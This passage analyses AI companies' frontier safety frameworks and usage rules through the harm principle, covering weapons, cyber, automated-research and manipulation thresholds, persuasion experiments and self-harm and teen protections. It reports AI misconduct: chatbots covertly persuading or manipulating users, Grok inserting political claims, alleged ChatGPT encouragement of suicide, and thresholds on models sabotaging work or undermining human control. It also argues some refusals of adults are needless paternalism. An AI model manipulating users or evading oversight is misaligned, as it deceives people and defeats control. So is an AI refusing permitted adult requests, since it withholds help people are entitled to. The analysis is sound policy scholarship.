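The frameworks that other large developers published in 2025 addressed harm to the same kinds of victim. Amazon's weapons threshold concerned a non-expert who could reliably produce and deploy a weapon with the model's help. Microsoft's covered weapons and highly destructive cyberattacks. Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes went further than the rest by including large-scale fraud against individuals and companies, which is still harm to people other than the user. xAI set one of its limits on the safeguard itself, saying that its models should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries. That limit defines how often the safeguard may fail without specifying whom it protects.

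### Lines that have moved

The companies have changed these thresholds several times, and not all in the same direction. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined catastrophic risk partly by harm to "many individuals". Version 2 (2025) raised this to thousands. A mass poisoning that killed 200 people could have counted as catastrophic under the 2023 definition, would have been too small under Version 2, and would count again under the Frontier Governance Framework.

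Google moved the other way in April 2026 when it added the tracked level for weapons. A model reaches that level if its help to actors with low to medium resources creates a "material risk" of attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. Google then has to develop safeguards, assess the remaining risk and approve it before releasing the model externally, but it need not write the full safety case that a critical level requires. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, assesses the two levels separately. Google doesn't define "significant" or "severe" with a number, so outsiders can't tell whether an attack that killed ten people would be significant, or whether one that killed 500 would be severe.

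Google's tracked level covers less severe harm, but it still concerns attacks, and even the victims of a small attack have not consented to it. The lower threshold therefore need not mean a shift towards protecting users. But a developer that restricts millions of people to prevent a lesser harm needs either better evidence that the harm is likely or a milder restriction. Google accepts this in principle, since it promises to apply its safeguards "proportionately" at the tracked level.

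Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is harder to classify. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. In May 2026 it revised its novel-weapons threshold to "better track the threat model of concern", according to the changelog, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the changes to the policy. Under the current text, a model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to take a new weapon from design to deployment without recruiting any of the scarce experts it would otherwise need. There are perhaps a few hundred such experts in the world.

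More attackers could fit the description than in the 2025 version, because Anthropic no longer requires a state and now has in mind teams that would be realistic for actual attackers. But the model has to provide more help. A model that halved a team's work but still left it needing a specialist would probably fall below the current threshold, because it wouldn't replace anybody, whereas under the first threshold it is enough to "significantly help". The current threshold is based on the assumption that expertise is the main obstacle, and whether the revision protects more people depends on whether that is true. If a lack of money, materials or organisation holds such teams back more, a model could be dangerous well before it could replace an expert.

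### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI is the only one of the three companies to set out a checklist for which dangers get a threshold at all. It borrowed partly from Meta. A capability becomes a Tracked Category, with tests before every covered release, only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. It is plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a chain of causes from the AI to the severe harm.
2. It is measurable, so that tests can follow how close a model is to enabling the harm.
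3. It is severe, on the scale of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. It is net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale or cost or with the same kind of attacker, using the tools of about 2021.
5. It is instantaneous or irremediable. People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

An injury to a single user can't meet the criteria. If an amateur mixed a home-made remedy with a model's help and died of it, the causal chain would be plausible, testers could measure how readily the model gives such advice, and the death would be irreversible. But a single death is far below the severity floor, and people were poisoning themselves with home remedies long before 2021, so the risk isn't new.

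Injuries to many users might meet OpenAI's criteria. Suppose a popular model recommended the same remedy to millions of people over a year and 3,000 of them died from it. OpenAI's definition of severe harm refers to "thousands of people", and it doesn't exclude users or people who accepted the risk. The harm might be net new, since no tool in 2021 gave personal advice on that scale. The strongest objection comes from the fifth criterion, which requires harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. The deaths would be spread over months, and OpenAI could correct the model once it noticed, so most of the harm would be neither. That is arguable, though, because the first few thousand deaths might occur before anyone noticed.

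So the criteria exclude harm to a single user because it is too small, and harm to many users, if at all, because it is too slow. Whether the victims consented makes no difference. In practice OpenAI's tracked categories concern harm to other people, but only because of the threat models it chose, since no rule in the framework requires this. If the company wants to claim that its thresholds rest on third-party harm, it could add a few words limiting the definition to people who have not accepted the risk. California's law doesn't mention consent either, though its requirement of a single incident happens to rule out most self-inflicted harm.

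The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that a risk has to meet all five criteria. The objection is strongest against the second, that the risk be measurable, because a danger may be enormous while the science of testing for it is poor. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological weapons as a Research Category, the class for abilities that don't yet meet the criteria, and explains in the Frontier Governance Framework that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also points to physical barriers such as access to fissile material, which are a better reason for giving nuclear weapons less attention. In OpenAI's defence, if nobody could test for a threshold, the company would have to guess when to apply safeguards. It also commits to developing threat models and tests for its Research Categories.

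### What consent would change

For the biological and chemical thresholds, the three questions about victims, consent and competence are easy to answer. The victims are the people an attacker wants to kill, so the reason for the threshold still applies even if the user gives fully informed consent. This holds for both Google's tracked level and Anthropic's comparison with COVID-19. OpenAI describes a model that runs the whole production process by itself, and in that case there may hardly be a user to ask for consent.

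Four of the thresholds mention the user's training because a model could make up for what an amateur lacks, which would turn a small number of possible attackers into a large one. In May 2025, Anthropic explained that its main worry about known weapons was large numbers of users with access to unguarded models, more than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The thresholds don't exempt experts for their skill, and OpenAI's Critical level is partly about what a model could do for them. If the concern were that unskilled people hurt themselves, neither company would have a reason to worry about experts.

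Cyber thresholds are a less clear case. An attack on a hospital or a power company injures people who never agreed to it, and the attacker's consent is irrelevant. But the owner of a computer system can agree to an attack on it, and companies often pay security testers to carry one out. Biology has no equivalent, since nobody can agree to an epidemic on behalf of a city. Someone who probes only their own machine is both user and victim, so the harm principle gives no reason to stop them. A developer can justify refusing these people only if it can't tell them apart from criminals, and that justification weakens once the developer can reliably check who owns the system.

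All nine thresholds therefore qualify as protecting third parties, though in the cyber cases a victim's consent can make an attack harmless. Refusals meant to enforce these thresholds may not all qualify. If a filter set up for a weapons threshold also blocked questions about household poisons, the threshold's wording wouldn't justify blocking those questions.

### Power, pace and oversight

Some thresholds cover risks other than attacks. Anthropic's threshold for automated research applies to AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or disrupt "the global balance of power". Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, but it currently tests only for AI research.

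A model can cross this threshold in two ways. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or Anthropic could observe or expect AI progress at twice the normal rate, with automation as a plausible cause and further acceleration likely. Twice the normal rate means two years' progress in one. If a normal year triples both computing power and efficiency, progress amounts to a factor of 9, and a doubled year would bring a factor of 9 × 9, or 81. Anthropic revised the threshold in July 2026 to exclude cases where AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress stays level or slows for other reasons. It excluded them because the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway process.

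OpenAI sets its Critical level for self-improvement at a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), sustained for several months. A superhuman research agent would also meet this level. The High level requires only the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google has one level for a model that has already sped up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate, and a higher one for a model that could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at about the same cost.

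The companies argue that faster research, though it injures nobody itself, would make other injuries harder to prevent. Anthropic expects that all the other threats it covers could then develop very quickly, OpenAI that its present oversight would no longer be enough to find new risks, and Google that society would be less able to manage AI. Three more passages are about oversight directly. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that could sabotage the company's work in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Google tracks models with enough stealth and situational awareness that it can't rule out their undermining human control. The second reason OpenAI gives for its High cyber threshold is that a model that could get past OpenAI's technical safeguards might ruin the company's ability to track every other risk.

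These reasons resemble those for the rule against blocking a fire exit. A blocked exit hurts nobody until there is a fire, and nobody can name the people who will be in the building that day. Yet the rule clearly fits the harm principle, because it protects those people and not the person who left the boxes there. Justifying the rule takes evidence that a fire is a real possibility and that the exit would make a difference. For AI research, it takes evidence that the later catastrophe is likely enough to worry about and that a slower pace or better monitoring would give people time to prevent it, and showing that research has doubled in speed does not establish either.

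The balance of power is a weaker ground. A country that discovers a much cheaper source of energy may disrupt it, and countries that sell oil will be worse off, but Mill saw no reason to interfere for the sake of losing candidates for an overcrowded profession, who were worse off too. Some shifts in power might even be improvements. To justify restrictions, Anthropic would have to say what harm the newly powerful could do to others, such as starting a war they expect to win or ruling people who can no longer resist. That harm is almost obvious for weapons development, but energy and robotics need a longer argument, which the threshold doesn't contain. An AI company also has an interest in the distribution of power, since fast research would put it among the winners, so a government or an international body would be a less partial judge of which disruptions the world should avoid.

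Ordinary users may notice little of this, because most of the measures apply to the developers. At OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, the framework requires only security controls on the model and no safeguards against misuse by customers. Anthropic plans to keep and analyse logs of its critical AI development work, and recommends that the industry guard against insiders with the highest access, including chief executives. It also recommends that a developer with fully automated research be able to argue that no user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm through its products. The reason for restricting users is again to stop them from attacking others.

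## Who is protected by a threshold for manipulation?

A threshold for manipulation is harder to classify than one for weapons, because the person talking to the model may be the one who gets hurt. Flynn and colleagues added such a threshold to Google's framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts during its interactions with people, and if this could reasonably lead to additional harm at severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change a lot.

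Google classes the threshold under misuse, so it has in mind someone who uses the model against someone else. But the wording doesn't specify who is talking to the model, and the framework doesn't list the high-stakes contexts. An investor tricked out of their savings or a voter deceived about a candidate might qualify. Google recommends the same protection against theft of the model as for its weapons and cyber thresholds. It argues against costlier measures because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself.

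### OpenAI drops persuasion and lists it again

OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework, in 2023, and graded models by the kind of human persuasion they could supply at almost no cost. A "Medium" model could be as persuasive as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a typical person. A "High" model could be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" and might swing elections. A "Critical" model could get almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interest. The Critical definition describes harm to the person persuaded, but OpenAI was concerned about control of nation-states, the extraction of secrets and interference with democracy, which also harm other people. OpenAI could not release a model that still scored above Medium with its safeguards in place.

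When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, it argued that many of the risks need society-wide solutions, such as standards for recording where content came from. It did not specify which of its five criteria persuasion failed. The only one thezvi could find was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. But thezvi objects that persuasion might be impossible to undo, because the people it had worked on would be persuaded not to try. This objection is serious for a model near the old Critical level, but weaker for current models, whose effects seem to mostly fade within months.

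Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected other reactions. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, said that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous to individuals such as children" and to people who know little about AI. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology was troubled that companies might drop a risk just as their models came close to posing it. An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named defended OpenAI, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release and partly because it is a vaguer and more mixed danger than a weapons attack. Radsch's argument for protecting users is a good reason for special rules for children, who may not be able to choose freely, but those rules don't depend on a threshold for mass harm.

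European regulators took the opposite course to OpenAI. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers must always assess harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code seems to include manipulation in order to protect democracy. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) notes that promoting democracy is one of the Code's objectives, but that the Code mentions specific risks to democracy only under manipulation. The group welcomed the mention but thought it too vague, particularly about elections and civic participation.

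OpenAI reintroduced manipulation as a risk in its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. It defines manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. But it sets levels only for the other three risks, so manipulation has no threshold, and it prefers monitoring for manipulation after release to testing beforehand.

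### Four ways to be persuaded by a model

Suppose a company that sells food supplements builds a chatbot that poses as a neutral health adviser and steers people to its pills. Developers call such a company an operator, meaning a business that builds a product on a model and writes the model's standing instructions. Although the victims are the ones using the model, they have not agreed to be deceived, so this is harm to others. A rule against the deception restricts the company and helps customers make their own decisions, much like the honest-advertising laws that Dworkin did not count as paternalism. It would be paternalist to stop the chatbot from openly recommending the pills to adults who knew it was a sales tool.

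The operator may also be the developer. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. A threshold aimed at outside threat actors is a poor defence against this, because the developer would have to treat itself as the threat.

Suppose a campaign worker asks a model for 500 versions of a leaflet. If the leaflets give a false polling date, they harm the voters who miss the election and everyone affected by the result. If the leaflets contain only honest arguments, a developer that refuses to help because readers might find them convincing is protecting adults from their own judgement. This is impure paternalism, because it restricts the worker for the readers' supposed good. Google's threshold probably covers neither kind of leaflet, because it concerns beliefs that change during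 interactions with the model. OpenAI's definition would cover the false leaflets if they were part of a coordinated campaign.

A model might also manipulate its user when nobody has told it to, for example by playing on the user's guilt to keep the conversation going. There is no human wrongdoer here, so the case doesn't fit Google's misuse category, and the only victim may be the user. But training a model not to do this isn't paternalist, since it takes nothing away from a user who never asked for the treatment. Barring adults from a subject because a model might manipulate them would be. (Emotional reliance on a chatbot is more complicated, because the user may want the relationship.)

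Refusing to persuade a user who wants to be persuaded is the clearest case of paternalism. A smoker might ask a model to argue them out of smoking, and even to frighten them a little. Nobody else is at risk, and the smoker has chosen both the aim and the method. A soft paternalist could check that the smoker is fit to choose, but a developer that still refused after that check would be replacing the smoker's judgement with its own. The user's consent stops mattering only when their new belief would endanger other people, as when someone asks a model to talk them into an act of violence.

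A model could use much the same ability in all four cases, so a threshold that measures only that ability doesn't determine whom it protects. That depends on whether the safeguards restrict the deceiver or the person who wants to hear the argument.

### What the experiments measured

Google DeepMind researchers try to separate manipulation from rational persuasion in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026). They define rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts and sound reasons that leaves people able to deliberate. Manipulation bypasses people's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. In their terms, manipulation always causes "process harm", because it fails to respect the person's ability to decide. It causes "outcome harm" only if it works and the new belief or action is bad for the person.

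The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using the model Gemini 3 Pro. Participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then had at least five exchanges with the model, which had a covert goal. In one version, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group instead read cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards, everyone rated the belief again and made two decisions about whether to act on it, one involving money.

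The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour, though the results varied by subject and country. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that it was least effective on health, where the researchers tried to influence which dietary supplements people preferred. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how many people's minds it changed. This is a problem for developers, because counting tactics in transcripts is much cheaper than running a study with thousands of people. The measure of success also counts people whom the model won over with good arguments, as Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge, so a high score does not necessarily show the kind of manipulation that would justify a threshold.

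The second set of experiments compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people held text conversations with either an AI or a human, without being told which. Most of the conversations were about British policy. On a 100-point scale of agreement, AI moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public, 5.9 further than professional canvassers and 4.6 further than elite debaters, some of them world champions.

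The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. People were also bad at noticing false claims, as their sense that the other party had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. This is a reason not to rely on the social defences that Google mentions, at least if those depend on individuals spotting falsehoods.

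In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with a conversation about something else, and canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity raised it by 6.6 pence. Neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later, when the researchers offered people a new bonus. Among people who answered again after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

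Both research teams arranged the persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what an operator could do in ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get to know it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them finished with one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

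Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much. If people had been voting on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would have shifted support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The range for the 1-point estimate is −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert argument might not have changed the vote at all.

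The covert version had a smaller effect partly because the chatbot had fewer opportunities to make the argument. Only 60% of the people with this version had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But the brief asides also had little effect when people did receive them. Among people who received the argument because of the instruction, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities received the argument more than twice as often but were no more persuaded.

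Velez and colleagues also think that a company would lose users if its chatbot persuaded them covertly. People with the covert version were a little more likely to find the chatbot biased and a little less willing to keep using it. These differences were under 0.15 points on a five-point scale, and neither their trust in the chatbot nor the number of messages they sent fell detectably. A company that badly wanted the votes might accept losing some users.

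### Are these effects severe?

The covert effect falls far short of the "systematic and substantial" change in Google's threshold. The open conversations come closer, but it is hard to say how much harm a 12.9-point shift on an agreement scale causes, and most of the shift disappears within a year. The donation study doesn't establish large financial harm either. At 21.3 pence per conversation, moving £1 billion would take about 4.7 billion conversations. But nobody could give more than £1, so the study doesn't show how well a model could persuade people to hand over their savings.

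A small effect could still decide an election. Suppose ten million people vote, all of them use the same chatbot, and half oppose the side its operator favours. If covert persuasion changed the votes of one in a hundred of those five million, 50,000 votes would switch and the margin would move by 100,000, or one percentage point. Some elections are closer than that. The example may overstate the operator's influence, because it assumes that everyone uses one chatbot and borrows an estimate from people whom the researchers paid to have at least ten conversations a week, on an issue chosen because opinions about it should be easy to change. The researchers would expect a smaller effect on a more polarised question. However, a determined company might have more influence than the estimate suggests, since it could train a model to persuade and wouldn't have to limit it to passing remarks.

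Whether a stolen election is a severe harm depends on the definition. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework measures severe harm in deaths, grave injuries and dollars, so a stolen election would count only for what the winners did afterwards. The EU's test includes effects on society as a whole, which makes it much easier to argue for covering manipulation. Mill would probably also consider a stolen election wrong, since he did not accept winning a competition by fraud, treachery or force. On that view, the deceived voters have a complaint even if the new government turns out to be good.

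A rule against fraud needs no evidence of mass harm, because fraud is wrong even when it has a single victim. A capability threshold does need such evidence, because it can lead to restrictions on people who have deceived nobody. The experiments give good evidence that models can out-argue skilled people in text, and that operators could use this dishonestly. They don't yet establish severe harm on the scale that Google and OpenAI use for weapons. A safeguard that made models less persuasive in general would also make them less useful, since much of their persuasive power comes from supplying a lot of information quickly, which people value.

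Restrictions on operators fit the evidence better. Covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could ask it the same questions over time and look for a political shift in the answers. The auditors would have to be independent because the developer may be doing the persuading. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could gain influence simply by choosing which positions their models will argue for. OpenAI's preferred monitoring can catch customers who run influence operations, but it is no check on OpenAI's own instructions to its models.

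## Where do developers protect users from themselves?

Developers restrict a good deal of conduct that endangers only the user, but mostly outside their safety frameworks. These rules appear in usage policies, which bind the user, and in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which describe how a model should behave and guide its training. If capability thresholds are drifting towards protecting users from themselves, such rules should be appearing in the frameworks, or the frameworks' safeguards should be enforcing them.

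### Self-harm, drugs, medicine and attachment

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit using the company's products for the "promotion or facilitation" of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a more detailed rule, which forbids users from asking for methods of self-harm or ways to hide it, or for methods of food restriction, purging or compensatory exercise that would contribute to an eating disorder. The rule applies even if they would use the answer only on themselves. Google's prohibited-use policy of December 2024 also bars people from using its generative AI to facilitate self-harm, though Google may make exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic purposes.

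Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a rule specifically about adults taking drugs. OpenAI bans the use of its products for illicit activities and goods. Anthropic bans illegally producing, acquiring, selling or distributing controlled substances, and more generally bans breaking the law. An adult who asks whether two drugs are dangerous together doesn't clearly break any of these rules, and the answer might save their life.

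The rules on medical advice mainly restrict businesses. OpenAI forbids anyone to offer others an AI tool that gives tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a recommendation about diagnosis or treatment before it reaches someone who might rely on it, and whoever provides the advice must disclose that AI produced it. Anthropic's rule is probably meant for clinics and apps, because it distinguishes the user from the individual who gets the advice, although read literally it would also require users to have a doctor review Claude's answers about their own symptoms. The rule exempts general information and help understanding a diagnosis that a doctor has already made.

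Emotional reliance on a chatbot is a newer concern. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card* introduced tests for unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* added attachment and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the company's standard safety testing. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

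The companies' descriptions of how their models should behave leave more to judgement. The goals in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included preventing serious harm "to users or others" and protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm". Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, including harm minimization, human agency and care. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asked Claude to weigh a person's welfare against their autonomy when a legal activity endangers only that person, and generally to err on the side of autonomy. This is close to Mill's view, but some bans in Anthropic's usage policy are stricter.

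### Teenagers, and adults mistaken for them

OpenAI treats minors differently from adults on principle. In September 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers (Brandom, 2025, *OpenAI will apply new restrictions to ChatGPT users under 18*). ChatGPT would stop flirting with them, and OpenAI would try to contact the parents of a teenager who used it to imagine suicidal scenarios. In October, Altman said OpenAI aimed to "treat adult users like adults" and promised erotica for adults who had verified their age. OpenAI's current usage policies contain no general ban on sexual content for adults, whereas Anthropic bans erotic chats for everyone.

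Separate rules for adults and teenagers require a way to tell them apart. OpenAI uses age prediction software, which estimates whether a person is under 18 from their account and how they use it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically moves people into a restricted version of ChatGPT if the software estimates that they are under 18 or if they give their age as 13 to 17. Adults placed there by mistake can leave by verifying their age, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).

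OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* makes four commitments. The first is to put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, and another calls for "neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults". The rules for teenagers set tighter limits on sexual content, dieting, dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods. The model must not take part in romantic roleplay with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

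Even fairly accurate age prediction could misplace many adults, because there are so many more adults than teenagers. In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and the software classifies 90% of each group correctly. It would move 90 teenagers into the restricted version and miss 10, but it would also move 90 of the 900 adults, so half the people in the teenage version would be adults. An adult who wants to leave must then prove their age, which means giving up some privacy. That loss may be justified, but adults bear it for the sake of children and gain nothing themselves.

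### The case for these rules

The strongest argument for the rules comes from users' deaths. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after long exchanges with ChatGPT. Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people”* reports that his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions, romanticised suicide and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. They also allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm and nobody intervened. By December 2025, OpenAI faced several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to suicide or psychosis, according to eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*.

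These are allegations, and a lawsuit doesn't show how often such things happen or whether the person would have lived without the chatbot. A test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, supports the narrower claim that the safeguards were weak. The group's *Fake Friend* (2025) reports that within minutes of simple interactions, ChatGPT gave researchers instructions related to self-harm, suicide planning, disordered eating and substance abuse, and that it sometimes wrote goodbye letters for children considering suicide.

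*OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* indicates that the number of people at risk is also large. Many of those people may be in a crisis that will pass. Feinberg's soft paternalism (protecting people only from choices that aren't voluntary enough) requires the clearest evidence of a voluntary choice when the harm is grave and irreversible, as death is. A person in despair may not meet that standard, and a model has no reliable way to find out. Children often won't meet it even when they are calm.

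Some of the behaviour the Raines allege is a defect in the product, like the unprompted manipulation discussed earlier, and preventing it isn't paternalistic. If a chatbot romanticises suicide or turns someone against their family, stopping it takes away no choice that the user is entitled to make.

### The case against them

The first objection is that refusing can do harm. Someone who mentions suicide may want a listener rather than methods, and a model that ends the conversation could leave them more alone. OpenAI seems to accept this. In *Our commitment to community safety*, it says that it may revoke the access of people who appear to be planning violence, but that with people at risk of self-harm it tries to calm the situation and guide them to crisis services. Its usage policies put violence and self-harm on the same list of prohibited uses, so the kinder treatment depends on how OpenAI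 enforces them.

It is also hard to know whether the rules help. Windows Central reports that an updated GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's desired behaviour in 91% of tests on self-harm and suicide, up from 77%. Compliance rose from 50% to 97% on emotional reliance, and from 27% to 92% on psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms. These were automated tests on difficult conversations, so they can't show whether fewer people came to harm. A model that also discouraged harmless attachments might still get a high score.

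Companies also have a motive besides their users' welfare, as the Model Spec's concern with legal and reputational harm shows. A lawsuit over a death is very expensive for a developer, while an adult who gets a useless answer about medication will probably just close the window. A company that responds to this difference will refuse too often, even if all its staff respect autonomy. Dissatisfied users can go elsewhere only as long as developers' rules differ. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) argue for collective action by the companies. This could spread good practices for handling crises, but it might also leave adults with nowhere else to ask.

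The rules fall differently on different users, so a single verdict on all of them would be misleading.

| Rule | Whom it restricts | Kind of restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits on dieting, romance and dangerous challenges | People under 18, and adults mistaken for them | Soft paternalism towards minors, a burden on the adults |
| Crisis lines and attempts to calm the user | People who seem at risk | Soft paternalism at most, since the user loses little |
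| No methods of self-harm | Everyone | Soft paternalism for people in crisis, hard for an adult with a settled and informed wish |
| No methods that feed an eating disorder | Everyone | Soft paternalism for people who are ill, but it may also catch competent adults |
| Professional involvement in tailored medical advice | Mainly businesses | Impure paternalism, because customers can't choose unchecked advice |
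| No real-money gambling (OpenAI) | Everyone | Overrides competent adults where gambling is legal, unless the reason is legal risk |
| No erotic chats (Anthropic) | Everyone | Hard to explain by injury; perhaps offence or reputation |

The rules for minors and for people in crisis are the easiest to defend. The ban on self-harm methods overrides the choices of some competent adults, such as a terminally ill person in a country where assisted dying is legal. It still seems justified as a default, because a mistake can't be undone and that person can ask a doctor. This reasoning doesn't support refusing to discuss the ethics of assisted dying or to explain the laws on it.

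Bans on eating-disorder methods are harder to apply fairly. A wrestler trying to make a weight class and a person with anorexia may ask nearly the same question. The model could respond with a question or two before it answers. Feinberg allowed this kind of temporary intervention to find out whether a choice is voluntary, but the model can't check whether the replies are true. A developer that refuses every such question is no longer trying to find out whether the choice is voluntary, so it has to justify the refusal as a hard paternalist would.

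### Where these tests sit in a system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, reports tests of user protection separately from the assessment under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is in chapter 10. The under-18 tests are in chapter 4, next to tests of how the model handles harmful requests in general. Chapter 6 covers mental health, after HealthBench, a set of tests that measure how useful the model is to patients and clinicians.

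The chapters also measure different things. The under-18 tests draw on some of the hardest conversations from real use and check whether the model's replies follow the rules for teenagers. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories: self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, emotional reliance, gore, and a category covering age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. In the mental health tests, simulated users try to draw out bad replies over long conversations, and OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies.

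Chapter 10 compares the model's abilities with the thresholds and then covers the safeguards. A model that became much worse at comforting a distressed teenager would get lower scores in chapters 4 and 6 but be no closer to any threshold in chapter 10. This layout is good evidence that OpenAI does not consider such scores when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Three kinds of drift

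The first kind of drift would occur if the text of a threshold came to include self-regarding harm, meaning harm to the person who chose the risk. None of the thresholds compared earlier includes it. Google's manipulation threshold might protect a deceived user, but that user hasn't accepted the risk. OpenAI's definition of severe harm applies regardless of consent, so OpenAI could write a threshold for self-regarding harm under it, but has not done so.

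In the second kind, a developer would build a safeguard for a threshold and then reuse it to police what users do to themselves. The published descriptions of these safeguards contain no instance of this either. According to the Astra card, a fast classifier checks whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, but not self-harm, and sends only the messages it flags to a stronger model that can block the reply. *Protecting well being of users* describes a separate Anthropic classifier for suicide and self-harm, which triggers a banner with helplines when it detects that someone may need support. Each company has built separate tools for the two problems, and Anthropic's tool for weapons would block the answer rather than offer help.

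The closest thing to an exception is OpenAI's "safety context" feature, which combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI tests it on both self-harm and violence, so it serves to protect both users and other people. But OpenAI describes it among its general protections, outside the Preparedness chapter, so it isn't an example of a threshold's safeguard being reused to protect users from themselves. A description of a system's design can't rule out every such reuse, and outsiders can't easily check, because a blocked answer doesn't show which filter stopped it.

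The third kind of drift is in the word "safety". Developers use it for both mass-casualty weapons and teenagers' diets, which may give the second subject some of the authority of the first. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra puts seven points in a single list, from the Critical threshold in cybersecurity to limits for users under 18. The system card describes the stricter rules for teenagers as "more restrictive thresholds", although they have nothing to do with the model's capabilities. Journalists may repeat the mixture, as Notebookcheck did when it reported Astra's biological risk level and its under-18 results one after the other.

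The first Model Spec, in 2024, already had one rule about "information hazards" that covered both catastrophic weapons and self-harm. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, thezvi proposed splitting the rule because one half is much more important to follow exactly and has to withstand far more determined attempts to bypass it. By February 2025, OpenAI had separate rules on self-harm, regulated advice and mental health, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Anthropic's wording has moved in the same direction. Its 2024 *Usage Policy* was meant to "help our users stay safe", while the current version aims to prevent real-world harm, though it still bans requests for self-harm methods.

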